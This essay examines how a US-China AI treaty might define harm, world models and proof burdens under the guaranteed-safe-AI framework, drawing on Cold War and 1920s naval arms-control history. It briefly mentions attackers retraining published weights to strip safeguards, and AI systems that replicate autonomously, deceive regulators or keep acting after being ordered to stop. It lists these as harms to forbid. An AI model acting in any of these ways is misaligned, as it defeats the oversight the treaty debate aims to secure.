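Drafters first have to decide whether $H$ covers a system's outputs or their consequences. A rule on outputs might forbid a model to print the recipe for a nerve agent. A rule on consequences would forbid it to contribute to a poisoning, so $W$ would have to predict what readers do with its answers. Outputs are much easier to check, but Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a substitute measure may track harm well in normal use and stop doing so once a system is optimised to satisfy it. A rule on outputs would also treat two models that print the same text alike, even if one answers only vetted laboratories and the other answers anybody.

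The word "causes" needs a definition too. In everyday reasoning, one thing causes another if the second wouldn't have happened without the first. Suppose the leading country publishes a model that can explain how to make a toxin, and the follower publishes an equally capable one a month later. If an attacker uses the follower's model, the follower can argue that the attacker would have got the same help from the leader's model, so its own didn't cause the harm. That test makes the leader responsible for each new danger and the follower for almost none. If the test were instead whether a model contributed to the harm, the follower would be responsible as well.

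The world model $W$ describes the users and attackers. In an example about translating software between programming languages, Dalrymple and colleagues sensibly put the attacker's powers in $W$ rather than in the safety specification. But a delegation that argued over the list of harms $H$ and left $W$ to its engineers could lose more through $W$ than it gained through $H$.

The length of $T$ matters because the chance of harm grows over time. If a model has a 0.05% chance of causing the harm in any month, independently of other months, the chance is 0.6% over a year and 5.8% over ten years. With $p$ at 1%, the model passes if $T$ is one year and fails if $T$ is ten years.

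Dalrymple and colleagues suggest deploying a system for a limited period, after which it shuts down or enters a safe mode unless it passes a new check. Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* describes a related design, in which the verifier only has to confirm, over a very short period, that a simpler backup controller could still bring the system back to safety. Both ideas need an operator who controls the running system. A developer that has published its model's weights can't switch off other people's copies, so a rule that certificates expire after a year would favour hosted models.

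The size of $p$ means little until the parties say what it applies to. If each answer has a one-in-a-million chance of containing something prohibited, a service that gives a billion answers a day would produce about 1,000 prohibited answers daily, and a service that gives a million would produce about one. The two services pass or fail together if $p$ is a limit per answer, but if it is a limit per country per day, the larger service has to be about a thousand times safer per answer.

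Finally, the formula doesn't settle who has to prove compliance or violation. Dalrymple and colleagues put the burden of proof on developers once a system passes some level of risk or capability. A treaty could instead require a government that alleges a violation to prove it. The choice matters a lot because proof can take a very large number of tests. At 95% confidence, it takes 299 attempts without a failure to show that a failure rate is below 1%, and about three million to show that it is below one in a million. For many systems, nobody will be able to prove either compliance or violation, so their legality will depend on who has the burden of proof.

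A burden of proof on developers would be harder for the country with less mature testing to meet. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, written for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, Sheehan and Singer (2025) judged that China's system for evaluating the risks of the most advanced models lagged behind the American one. A burden on the accuser would favour hosted models, because a rival can download published weights and test them for months but can only send questions to a hosted model, and the owner may notice.

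### One limit and several kinds of attacker

An invented example shows how much can depend on $W$. Party A's developer offers its model only as a service, while Party B's developer also publishes its model's weights. The treaty allows at most a 1% chance that an attacker gets a prohibited output in 1,000 attempts.

Suppose first that attackers can only use the services, and that each attempt succeeds with a probability of one in a million. The chance of at least one success is

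$$1-(1-10^{-6})^{1000} \approx 0.1\%$$

Both models pass easily.

Now suppose that attackers can hold and retrain any weights they can obtain, and that a retrained model always gives them what they want. For B's model, they only need to download a file, so the probability is close to 100%. For A's model, they have to steal the weights first. If the chance of theft is $\theta = 0.5\%$, and attackers who fail to steal the weights fall back on the service, the total is

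$$\theta + (1-\theta)\times 0.1\% \approx 0.6\%$$

A still passes and B fails by a wide margin. The treaty doesn't need to mention open or closed models, because the line about what attackers can hold separates them.

| Attackers in $W$ | A, hosted only | B, published weights |
|---|---|---|
| People who use the services | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| People who can retrain any weights they obtain, with a 0.5% chance of theft | 0.6% | Nearly 100% |
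| The same, but with a foreign intelligence service that has a 10% chance of theft | 10.1% | Nearly 100% |
| The developer's own government | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |

A could defend the second row by correctly pointing out that people retrain published models to remove their safeguards. The first row favours B by leaving this out. B might reply that a developer should be responsible for the model it released, not for what others later do to it, which is how the law treats many ordinary products. But the formula is about risk rather than responsibility, and if the purpose is to prevent the harm, I expect most engineers would include retraining.

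A's own result depends on a guess about theft. A passes at 0.5% but would fail if the chance of theft were above about 0.9%, and nobody can measure it that precisely. The most capable thief may be B's intelligence service. A would then have to argue that its rival's spies are unlikely to succeed, and B couldn't correct the estimate without revealing what those spies can do.

The limit of 1,000 attempts suits A as well. A service can block an account that keeps asking about nerve agents, but someone with the weights on his own computer can try as often as he likes. With 100,000 attempts, even an attacker who never retrained the model would have a 9.5% chance of success.

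An inspection rule could reverse the advantage. If the treaty required foreign inspectors to run each model on the inspectors' own machines, B would lose nothing, because it has already published its weights, but A would have to give its guarded weights to its rival's inspectors. If this added a 2% chance of a leak, A's total would rise from 0.6% to about 2.6%, so A would break the safety limit by obeying the inspection rule. B could defend the rule honestly too. A company that hosts its own model could show inspectors a safer version than the one it runs for other customers, while inspectors with their own copy would at least know what they were testing.

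The division between open and closed models doesn't follow national borders exactly. For example, OpenAI published the weights of two models in August 2025. Chinese experts have also accepted part of A's argument. China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, a non-binding document of September 2025, warns that open models make it easier for criminals to train malicious ones. Sheehan and Singer call this the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of published weights, but they are unsatisfied with the proposed remedy, a stronger assessment of how flaws spread from one model to others. A Chinese delegation that wanted to exclude retraining from $W$ would have to explain why its own government's experts had listed it as a risk.

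### What "safety" covers in Beijing and Washington

The two governments would also bring different lists of harms. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so translators have to choose. A Chinese national standard for generative AI, in force since November 2025, has "security" in its drafters' English title. *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), a translation by Georgetown University's research centre CSET, mostly uses "safety" because the standard deals more with accidents than with deliberate abuse.

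The standard, which is aimed mainly at public services that can shape opinion or mobilise people, already requires at least 90% of a model's sampled outputs to be free of 31 listed types of risk. Testers count what the model produces before any filter changes it, so $S$ is the model rather than the finished product. Developers also can't use a source of training data if more than 5% of a sample from it contains "illegal and unhealthy" information.

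Some of the listed risks, such as discrimination and the disclosure of personal information, would be familiar in any country, but others are political. The standard is based on an official document of February 2024, whose list begins with content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system, damages the country's image or undermines social stability. A related draft on training data, also translated by CSET, puts violations of "socialist core values" first.

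*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) finds that catastrophic risks have entered Chinese policy through non-binding documents, while the binding rules concentrate on content. Framework 2.0, the main example, warns of losing control over knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons, and proposes keeping related sensitive data out of training. It also calls for humans to keep the final decision and for circuit breakers in extreme situations. Hong Yanqing, a Chinese professor of cybersecurity, wrote that a principle added in this version must guard against runaway risks that could threaten human survival, according to China Daily (2025).

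Sheehan and Singer think the framework is meant mainly for Chinese regulators and companies, which makes it better evidence of what officials believe than a diplomatic statement. They also expect China to turn such guidance into binding standards much faster than the United States does. But they don't expect content control to lose its priority.

The Trump administration has tended to avoid the word "safety". In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In its AI Action Plan the following month, the White House still asked the centre to test whether leading models could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party talking points or censor their answers. The American document therefore covers political content too, but the harm it describes is censorship.

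More recent American statements are closer to the Chinese framework. Before the September 2026 summit, Bessent named uncontrolled agents and cyberattacks by non-state groups among the risks the two sides had discussed, according to the news site Arab48. In November he said he expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment "firmly in command", as the Russian state outlet Sputnik reported in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

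| Concern | Chinese position | American position | Possible entry in $H$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political content | Binding rules against content that threatens stability | Tests for censorship and party propaganda | The system produces content that undermines social stability, or it censors political facts |
| Weapons | Warning in a non-binding framework | Government tests of leading models | The system gives working instructions for a chemical weapon |
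| Loss of control | Humans keep the final decision | Human judgment stays in command | The system keeps acting after its operator orders it to stop |

Each entry would burden the parties differently. Chinese developers already filter content for social stability, but American ones would have to start, and American courts would probably strike down a law requiring it. The entry on weapons would be hardest to meet for developers that publish their weights, for the reasons in the example of A and B. The entry on stopping would be most burdensome for the country that runs the most agents.

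The two political entries also contradict each other. If someone asks a model what happened in Tiananmen Square in June 1989, a full answer could count as harm under the Chinese entry, and a refusal could under the American one. No system could satisfy both, so the governments would have to leave political content out of a joint list or write separate national clauses.

There is more agreement on other subjects, at least in general terms. In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) compared 44 American and Chinese government and company documents. They found at least moderate overlap on every major category of risk except privacy. Two of the researchers judged the degree of overlap separately and settled their differences by discussion.

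They had collected the documents in April 2024, before Trump cancelled the Biden executive order that supplied much of the American material. They also counted overlap between categories, which is much easier to reach than agreement on a definition. Both countries' documents call for transparency, for instance, but a verifier would need to know which facts a developer must disclose and to whom.

Neither list includes falling behind, a harm that worries officials in both capitals. Baker and colleagues report that the Chinese government retreated from stricter AI proposals amid discussion that failing to develop was "the greatest threat to security". They quote a similar American worry that aggressive regulation would give ground to China. A government that thinks this way will judge each entry in $H$ partly by how much it slows the other side.

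### What a certificate proves

Suppose the two governments agree to assume that attackers can only use the services, and a verifier certifies B's model at 0.1%. Even if the proof is correct, anyone can still download the weights, retrain the model and get the prohibited output. The certificate proves that B complies with the agreed text, but not that the text is complete or burdens both parties equally. It may also make a bias harder to challenge, because the party that complains will seem to be disputing the mathematics.

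Critics of guaranteed safe AI have raised a more general form of this problem. Zac Hatfield-Dodds argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that the approach only moves the difficulty, because someone then has to show that the world model matches reality closely enough. He would prefer researchers to work out directly which threats concern them.

Ammann replies that a world model can be reliable without being exact. A model might specify only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees. This can be true even if the model doesn't predict the exact temperature, and it may be all that a safety proof needs. Engineers call such a model a sound overapproximation, because it allows for everything that can happen and for some things that can't. A critic who commented on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* called it "risible" to claim that useful models of this kind are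 feasible. Soundness alone doesn't make a model useful, because a model that allows for every imaginable event is sound but can't show that anything is safe.

Even if Ammann is right, caution isn't neutral between the parties. Let $W'$ allow for everything in $W$ and for some further possibilities. The worst case under $W'$ is then at least as bad as under $W$:

$$\max_{w \in W'} \Pr_w[H] \;\ge\; \max_{w \in W} \Pr_w[H]$$

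A more cautious world model can therefore never make a system look safer, but it can hurt one party far more than the other. In the example above, allowing for retraining and theft raised A's figure from 0.1% to 0.6% and B's from 0.1% to nearly 100%.

Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that nobody can prove a DNA sequence harmless, because that would require simulating a whole human body. In 2022 a leading simulation covered a single, unusually simple cell for 20 minutes of simulated time, and a body has about 36 trillion cells. Ammann answers that a cautious test could be much simpler. It would compare each protein made by a virus with the proteins on the surface of a human cell, and reject the sequence if any of them can help the virus enter the cell.

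Ammann acknowledges that this test would also reject some helpful gene therapies. In a treaty, those rejections would mainly hurt the country with the larger gene therapy industry. The test could also miss sequences that do harm in other ways. Dickson mentions one inserted directly into a cell's DNA with a gene-editing tool.

Dickson objects more broadly that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the physical world. Engineers used formal verification on the software that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021, but their proof covered certain faults in the program, not the landing itself or a defective transistor in the computer. According to one analysis that Dickson cites, software accounted for only about 20% of the risk that a Mars mission would fail. Supporters of guaranteed safe AI accept this limit and would add a monitor that compares the world model's predictions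 with what happens and switches to a backup if they differ. In the example, the monitor would help A more than B, because nobody can monitor all the private copies of a published model.

Some harms may be impossible to define precisely enough for any proof. Dickson points out that a genuine photograph shown out of context can mislead people, so even a rule against misinformation has no clear boundary. Ammann agrees that the approach isn't promising for chatbots, because natural language is too open, and recommends it for subjects that science understands well, such as electrical grids. If so, a provable $H$ could include neither the Chinese list of political content nor much of what worries Americans about chatbots and weapons. The parties would be left with properties that a verifier can check, such as Ammann's example that a group of computers used no more than a given number of operations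 in training. That would bring back the one-sided effects of compute thresholds, even though compliance could be proved.

Dickson also asks how anyone can know that a proof describes the machine in front of them. Ammann would link the certificate to the system with cryptography and tamper-resistant hardware. This seems workable in principle, but the parties must then trust the hardware too. American companies design most of the world's leading AI chips, so China would have good reason to ask who designed the hardware that does the checking.

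The strongest argument for certificates is that they force people to state their assumptions. Dalrymple and colleagues compare this with other dangerous industries, where a developer lists the premises behind its safety calculation and a regulator can challenge them. A written $W$ would at least let the other side find a one-sided definition, though it wouldn't prevent one. How much that helps depends on whether both governments have enough experts to read a world model that may run to thousands of pages.

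### Work on specifications between states

Scientists have come closest to writing $H$ jointly. At a 2024 meeting in Beijing, a group that included Chinese and Western researchers agreed on several "red lines" for AI. Siddiqui and colleagues mention two, autonomous replication and the deception of regulators. The group could not bind any government, and its red lines would need much more work before a verifier could use them. For example, a company copies its own models between data centres every day, so a rule on replication has to say when a copy counts as autonomous.

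The two governments don't seem close to that kind of detail. Specialists told VOA they didn't expect talks on comprehensive AI governance. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thought the modest results of the September summit might already be close to the most the relationship would allow.

Researchers have paid more attention to checking compliance than to negotiating the rules. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) examines how Washington and Beijing could each verify the other's compliance with an agreement, even if the other spent billions of dollars on cheating. It does not cover collective decision-making procedures. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) considers whether cooperation would spread dangerous abilities or sensitive information, and finds that verification methods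 and shared protocols may be suitable for joint research by rivals.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) comes closer to addressing who writes the rules. It describes two kinds of agreement between states, both based on chips with built-in mechanisms that can check what their owners do with them. In the first, states use the chips only to verify that everyone is following agreed norms. A state that breaks the norms or won't prove its compliance can expect the others to retaliate, probably by ceasing to comply themselves. In the second, states write an international ruleset that the hardware helps to enforce.

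A one-sided definition would matter more in an agreement enforced by the chips themselves than in one that relied on verification. If a treaty relied on verification, a government that found a rule unfair could break it and accept the consequences, as states have long done. If the rule were built into the chips, they wouldn't run the forbidden program, and the government would need the other parties' consent to change the definition.

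## How to tell a self-serving definition from a reasonable one

A government that would need its rivals' consent to change a definition has to judge it before signing. An unequal effect proves little, because almost any definition affects two countries differently. The government would also want to know whether the other side chose the wording for that effect. American records from the Cold War show officials choosing wording for its unequal effect, but they also show other reasons for one-sided rules.

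### Why a state might want an unequal treaty

In *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018), the historian John Maurer distinguishes three aims of arms control and links each to a belief about what causes war. People who blame arms industries and the culture around them want disarmament. People who blame particular weapons, especially those that reward striking first, want stability, so they would limit those weapons but not the ones that help a defender. People who blame aggressive states want advantage, so they think a treaty should hold those states back and keep peaceful ones stronger.

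A state that seeks advantage can openly demand stricter limits on its rival, or it can use an asymmetric definition by proposing equal limits on a kind of weapon that matters more to the rival. Maurer doesn't dismiss seeking advantage as cynical, because a stronger peaceful state might deter an aggressive one. A negotiator could therefore sincerely believe that a one-sided rule makes war less likely. This reasoning is difficult to apply because most governments consider themselves the peaceful side.

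Stability isn't a neutral aim either. A paper from the National Institute for Public Policy (2025), an American think tank, argues that Washington's rivals reject the American idea of stability because it preserves the status quo. It concludes that meaningful arms control is impossible. That conclusion seems too strong, since the United States and the Soviet Union signed several treaties while they disagreed about the status quo.

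Maurer lists four reasons the disadvantaged side might sign. The other side may have tricked it, or its leader may be politically weak and want credit for a treaty. Each side may get a different advantage, as when Japan accepted fewer battleships in return for a ban on new American bases. Or the two governments may expect different futures, so that each thinks it got the better deal.

### The Pentagon's changing idea of a fair number

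Maurer's main example is the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, which limited systems for shooting down incoming missiles. Melvin Laird, President Richard Nixon's first defense secretary, and his deputy David Packard believed American electronics and computing would produce a much better system than the Soviet Union could build. But Congress was reluctant to pay for it, and in August 1969 the first phase got through the Senate only on the vice president's tie-breaking vote.

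| Period | Sites Laird and Packard hoped or expected to build | Limit they favoured |
|---|---|---|
| Early 1969 | 12 | One that allowed all 12 |
| Late 1969 | 2 | Very low limits for both sides |
| 1971 | 4 | Four American sites for each Soviet one |

The Soviet Union had accepted low limits in principle in 1970, so the American delegation spent much of the following year trying to withdraw its own proposal. The Pentagon then suggested that the United States could put thousands of small interceptors beside its missile silos while the Soviet Union kept a single site at Moscow. Nixon and his national security adviser, Kissinger, thought the Soviet Union would accept only equality, and the treaty allowed each country two sites.

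Any one of these positions might have had a good military reason. The sequence reveals the motive, because the Pentagon changed the number it wanted whenever its hopes of funding changed. But the evidence comes from American archives, and Maurer describes what we know of Soviet motives as limited and mixed.

### Schlesinger and throw-weight

James Schlesinger, who became defense secretary in 1973, wanted to use the SALT II talks to reduce the Soviet lead in throw-weight, the payload a missile can carry. According to the Pentagon's official history, *SALT II*, he told President Ford's advisers that the heaviest Soviet missiles had about eight times the throw-weight of America's Minuteman III. He feared an attack on America's missile silos, as the American negotiators of 1972 had.

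In early 1974 officials studied an equal limit on the throw-weight of land-based missiles with multiple warheads. The Pentagon and Kissinger's staff preferred different versions, but both set the limit at 1.3 million pounds. That was exactly the throw-weight of the 550 Minuteman IIIs the United States already planned to have. At Schlesinger's ratio, the Soviet Union would have used up the same limit with about 69 of its heaviest missiles, and could not have deployed any other land-based missiles with multiple warheads.

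Two of Kissinger's aides had already noticed the pattern, writing that an earlier set of proposals asked for little or no American sacrifice but would make the Soviet Union stop at least one new missile programme. Another aide, Jan Lodal, later pointed out that throw-weight was only one measure of strength and that the United States led in accuracy, warheads and bombers.

Schlesinger still had a serious argument. The Pentagon wanted to be able to answer a limited attack with a limited one, and Minuteman was the force that could change targets quickly. He also seemed willing to accept equal numbers of warheads, where the United States was ahead, if Moscow limited throw-weight. But the Air Force itself thought people greatly exaggerated the danger to Minuteman, and Kissinger asked why that danger mattered if the submarines and bombers would survive. Counting throw-weight made most sense to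 someone who already accepted the Pentagon's strategy.

### Rules chosen because outsiders can check them

One innocent explanation for a one-sided rule is that the parties could verify it. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that states limit few weapons because inspections can reveal too much. An inspector who looks for a banned weapon may also learn how to attack the base that holds it. If $\tau$ is the probability that monitoring detects cheating, a treaty with inspections is possible only if

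$$\underline{\tau} \le \tau \le \overline{\tau}$$

If the level of inspection is below $\underline{\tau}$, cheating is too tempting. If it is above $\overline{\tau}$, the inspecting side learns so much that it would rather exploit the information than keep the agreement. When $\underline{\tau}$ is higher than $\overline{\tau}$, no level of inspection works, and the parties can limit only what they can watch well enough on their own.

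The naval treaties fit this account. Spies and newspapers could follow the construction of a battleship for years. Britain, by contrast, resisted inspections of its wider forces, partly because inspectors would see how small its stocks of war material were. The First Lord of the Admiralty worried about revealing the "bareness of the cupboard".

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, looked at 24 technologies that states have used as weapons. They asked how easily an observer could tell military from civilian uses, and how widely armed forces and the economy relied on each technology. Prospects for arms control were worst when the two uses looked alike and the technology was widespread, because inspectors then have to look closely and are likely to see other secrets. A proposed freeze on missiles failed in 1964, when the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for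 military and space rockets. By the early 1970s, observers could tell the two apart because only the missiles were in silos, which removed one obstacle to the SALT agreements.

The data set covers complete weapons and the vehicles that carry them, not components such as microprocessors, but the reasoning probably extends to AI chips. Negotiators may count large groups of chips because outsiders have some chance of finding them, and any advantage to the country with fewer chips could be a by-product.

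Verification explains which weapons the treaties covered better than it explains the details of their definitions. A spy could see a battleship on the slipway but couldn't weigh it precisely, with or without fuel. Nobody could tell a cruise missile's range from its shape, so a threshold of 600 km was hardly easier to check than one of 2,000 km. In the ABM talks, some American officials argued for a total ban because it would be easier to verify than a limit. The Pentagon preferred a treaty that let it keep testing, even though allowing tests made Soviet cheating harder to detect.

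### Forces too different for a neutral rule

The two sides' forces may also differ so much that every counting rule favours one of them. Suppose one side has 1,700 missiles and 570 heavy bombers, and the other has 2,300 missiles and 160 bombers. These are close to the American and Soviet figures of the late 1970s. For each counting rule, the table shows an equal limit set at the smaller of the two sides' totals.

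| Counting rule | Bomber-heavy side | Missile-heavy side | Who must cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only missiles count | 1,700 | 2,300 | Missile-heavy side, by 26% |
| A bomber counts as one missile | 2,270 | 2,460 | Missile-heavy side, by 8% |
| A bomber counts as three missiles | 3,410 | 2,780 | Bomber-heavy side, by 18% |

The two sides' totals are equal only if a bomber counts as about 1.46 missiles. But that number depends on the sizes of the two forces, not on what a bomber can do, so the "neutral" number would change if either side built another hundred bombers.

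Kissinger ran into the same problem when the American government made equality its goal. He asked whether that meant an equal ability to strike first, to strike back, or to destroy the other country, or equal numbers of launchers and warheads. The United States could be ahead on one measure and behind on another, so an official could prefer any of them in good faith.

### Rules that came out of disputes at home

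Some definitions had more to do with arguments inside one government than with the rival. Schlesinger complained that the Pentagon was negotiating with Kissinger's staff as well as with the Russians.

In January 1976 the Pentagon supported an option that counted surface ships armed with cruise missiles towards the limit on multiple-warhead missiles. Ford asked the Navy how many such missiles it planned to put on each ship. Admiral James Holloway replied that the Navy had no programme for them, and that the Pentagon had included the rule to "help kill" the idea. Ford said he was dumbfounded. A Soviet analyst who saw only the proposal might have taken it for a real concession, or looked for a trap in it, when it was partly a way for American officials to stop an American weapon.

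The equal ceiling of 2,400 launchers agreed at Vladivostok also owed a lot to domestic politics. Brezhnev had offered 2,400 for his side and 2,200 for the Americans. Kissinger told Ford that the United States planned to have only 1,976 launchers, and that the extra 200 Soviet launchers would bring no meaningful military advantage. He still advised Ford to insist on equal numbers because of the likely political reaction to unequal ones, so the United States bargained for room it didn't plan to use.

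### Three tests

A one-sided rule can have many origins, so a government needs a way to compare definitions without reading the other side's archives. Three tests can help.

The burden test compares what each party would have to give up under the proposed definition and under plausible alternatives. Because the definitions may use different units, it's better to compare shares than amounts, dividing each party's burden by its planned holdings:

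$$s_i(d) = \frac{b_i(d)}{m_i(d)}$$

In the example of missiles and bombers, the bomber-heavy side might propose to count only missiles. The proposer would then cut nothing, while its rival would have to cut 26%, its largest cut under any of the three rules. Counting each bomber as one missile would still favour the proposer, but much less. A proposal at the end of the range that favours its proposer needs a better justification than one near the middle.

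A definition passes the exchange test if its proposer would keep it if the two sides' holdings were swapped. Negotiations sometimes come close to testing this in practice. In 1978 and 1979 the superpowers discussed a ban on anti-satellite weapons, and Vaynman and Volpe report that Soviet negotiators frequently asked to include the American Space Shuttle, which they feared could attack their satellites. The Americans answered that they would never use it that way. In the dispute over the Soviet Backfire bomber in the same years, the two governments switched arguments, with Washington judging the plane by what it could do and Moscow by what it was for.

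The gap test checks whether the chosen number falls between the two sides' holdings, so that it restricts the rival and spares the proposer. For a limit $L$, this means

$$m_{\text{proposer}} \le L < m_{\text{rival}}$$

On its own this is weak evidence, because a cruise missile range cutoff picked at random from anything up to 4,000 km had a 79% chance of falling between the Soviet navy's 550 km and the American navy's 3,700 km. A cutoff just above the range of the proposer's own weapons is more suspicious. The chance of landing within 50 km above the Soviet missiles' range, as the 600 km cutoff did, was only about 1%. That figure exaggerates the coincidence, since negotiators like round numbers and start from weapons they know. The cutoff was also useful to Washington, since Kissinger told colleagues after Vladivostok that it protected a short-range missile meant for American bombers.

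The following table applies the tests to three arms control cases and to MIRI's proposed ban on AI training runs above $10^{24}$ operations.

| Definition | Burden compared with alternatives | Would the proposer keep it after an exchange? | Is the number in the gap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard displacement without fuel, which the Americans wanted | Close to the best available for long-range navies, and counting half the fuel would have favoured them less | Doubtful, since Britain accepted it for battleships and objected when it wanted smaller ships | Doesn't apply, because the dispute was over the unit |
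| Backfire as a heavy bomber, an American proposal | Up to 400 Soviet planes would count by one-way range, but a test based on reaching the other's homeland would add many American ones | No, since Washington kept its own aircraft in Europe out of the talks | Can't say, because the parties never agreed on a range |
| 600 km line for naval cruise missiles, a Soviet proposal | No cut in Soviet missiles at 600 or 2,000 km, but the lower line rules out more American ones | Doubtful, since the Soviet Union later developed long-range naval missiles too | Yes, and just above the Soviet missiles |
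| MIRI's cap on training | Both sides must cut, though a unit that included running models could shift the burden | Yes, since MIRI has no large models to protect | No, since DeepSeek-V3 used more than three times the limit and the largest American models used more still |

The Backfire proposal does worst on the exchange test. American planners knew their own FB-111 was similar enough that counting one would probably mean counting the other. The Pentagon had also concluded that the Soviet Union had optimised the Backfire for targets near Soviet borders, which was roughly what Moscow had been saying.

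MIRI's cap does best, but it still wouldn't affect the two countries equally. Suppose the leader plans a training run of $10^{26}$ operations and the follower one of $10^{25}$. The leader would have to cut its run by 99% and the follower by 90%, which are similar shares. But the leader would give up 11 times as many operations, and it would lose its advantage in computation because both would end at the same cap. A government that cares mainly about staying ahead would consider this very unequal.

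### Where the tests fail

None of these tests can prove what a negotiator intended. The 600 km line looks suspicious, but no document cited here shows that a Soviet official chose it because of the 550 km missiles. The sequence of ABM proposals is better evidence of motive, and we have it only because the American government later opened its files.

A self-interested proposer can also be right, as the American delegates of 1922 were about the fuel their ships needed. A government can use the exchange test to decide how far to trust the person making the argument, but it still has to judge the argument separately. An accidental bias can harm a country as much as a deliberate one, so a government shouldn't accept a bad definition just because its rival seems sincere.

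A party can manipulate the burden test by adding extreme alternatives to the list, so that its own proposal looks moderate, or by inflating its plans. As defense secretary in 1973, Elliot Richardson asked the Joint Chiefs how much leverage their new weapons gave them in the talks, and then asked, "Can we propose another program?" Kissinger's aides warned that Moscow would take real programmes more seriously than ones that were only "a gleam in the Pentagon eye". A rival with worse intelligence might not be able to tell which programmes were real.

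How much the United States gave up in the ABM Treaty depends on which plan is used as the baseline. The Pentagon wanted 12 sites in 1969, so the treaty's limit of two could be counted as a concession of ten. But by late that year Laird and Packard expected money for only two, and the treaty allowed that many.

All three tests also focus on what a treaty limits and can miss what it permits. The ABM Treaty gave both sides the same number of sites but permitted research on new kinds of defence, and it let either side withdraw if its supreme interests were at stake. Maurer explains that its supporters in the Pentagon regarded it as temporary and wanted to hold back Soviet defences while American technology improved. In December 2001 the United States announced that it would withdraw, then began testing and deploying new systems. A comparison of holdings at the signing couldn't have shown the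 advantage these supporters hoped to gain later.

The side a definition favours can change much faster in AI than it could with warships. Suppose a treaty sets a threshold of $10^{25}$ operations when the leader's largest model is above it and the follower's, at $3 \times 10^{24}$, is below. The rule covers only the leader's model, so it looks as if the follower wrote it. But if the follower's training runs grow four- to fivefold a year, as the largest ones have done, it will cross the threshold in nine or ten months. Cheaper training methods could let it stay below for longer. A navy in 1922 could predict most of its rival's fleet years ahead because ships took years to build. An AI developer can start or stop publishing its weights in a single day, and that alone could reverse which country a definition favours.

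## How one-sided definitions have been repaired, and what would carry over to AI

A government that finds a definition one-sided can stay in the talks and propose a different rule, or accept the rule along with a way to change it later. American and British negotiators looked for a different rule in the late 1920s, during a three-year dispute over cruisers. The Washington Treaty had limited the size of these medium-sized warships but not their number.

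### Large cruisers and small ones

The United States, Britain and Japan met in Geneva in the summer of 1927 to close that gap. The Americans had few overseas bases, so they wanted cruisers of 10,000 tons with 8-inch guns, the largest the Washington Treaty allowed. Britain had bases around the world and long trade routes to patrol, so it wanted many smaller ships.

Each side proposed a rule that suited its own plans. According to Braisted's *On the General Board of the Navy, Admiral Hilary Jones* (1991), the United States wanted to cap its own and Britain's cruiser fleets at 250,000 to 300,000 tons each, without separating large cruisers from small ones. Britain wanted two classes, with a strict limit on the large one, and 70 to 75 cruisers in all. The American admiral Hilary Jones calculated that that many cruisers would total 600,000 tons.

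Under a cap of 300,000 tons, the United States could have built 30 of the largest cruisers, while 70 British ships would have averaged less than 4,300 tons. Under the British rule, the Americans would have had to use much of their allowance on ships they considered too small for the Pacific. They raised their proposed cap to 400,000 tons, but Jones assumed, probably wrongly, that Britain would let them build 25 large cruisers within it. The conference failed in August. By early 1929 Congress had raised the number of large American cruisers, including those not yet built, to 23.

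### A formula for a warship's value

In April 1929 the new American president, Herbert Hoover, tried another approach. His delegate at a League of Nations disarmament commission proposed a "yardstick", a formula that would turn a ship's characteristics into one number, so that negotiators could compare a fleet of large cruisers with a fleet of small ones. Price (1989), in *A Study of the General Board of the U.S. Navy, 1929-1933*, notes that nobody had consulted the navy. Hoover then asked Jones for a formula, and Jones suggested

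$$E = D \times A \times G$$

Here $D$ is the displacement in tons. $A$ is 1 for a new ship and falls by 0.02 a year. Jones set $G$ at 1 for 8-inch guns and 0.96 for 6-inch guns. A new 10,000-ton cruiser with 8-inch guns would count as 10,000, and a ten-year-old 5,000-ton cruiser with 6-inch guns would count as $5{,}000 \times 0.8 \times 0.96 = 3{,}840$.

The General Board, a panel of senior officers who advised the navy secretary, preferred to leave guns out of the formula. It also thought a cruiser lost half its value in twenty years, while Jones put the loss at 40%. The Board objected that the age and gun factors were subjective, and the experts' disagreement about guns supports this. Jones rated the 6-inch gun highly because it fired faster and was just as effective at normal battle ranges. Another admiral told the secretary of state, Henry Stimson, that the 8-inch gun's range was "overwhelmingly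 superior". Both could be right, because a gun's value depends on the distance at which the ships fight, so the formula depended on test conditions, as the Backfire's range later did.

The commission in Geneva adjourned without debating the formula, and TIME reported that neither Britain nor Japan had asked to see it. The American and British governments negotiated directly that summer, but the Americans kept the values in their formulas secret, so the British could not check how the Americans had worked out that two fleets were equal.

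By September Britain had come down to 50 cruisers totalling 339,000 tons, 15 of them large. Hoover summoned the Board to the White House and had its secretary calculate an equal American fleet. Using size and age, he got 21 large cruisers, ten existing smaller ones and five new smaller ones. Adding the gun factor reduced the new smaller cruisers to four and a half. Stimson then drafted a telegram saying that the Board accepted figures like these as parity. The admirals protested that they had only confirmed the arithmetic, but by that evening they had agreed to 21, ten and five.

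The remaining dispute was one that the formula couldn't settle. The American navy wanted 21 large cruisers and Britain would accept only 18, partly because of Japan. Price reports that the British prime minister, Ramsay MacDonald, calculated that 23 large American cruisers would entitle Japan to 16, one more than Britain would have. With 18 American ships, Japan would get 13, and he hoped to persuade it to accept 12. (These numbers fit the 70% of American strength that Japan wanted, not the 60% in the Washington Treaty.)

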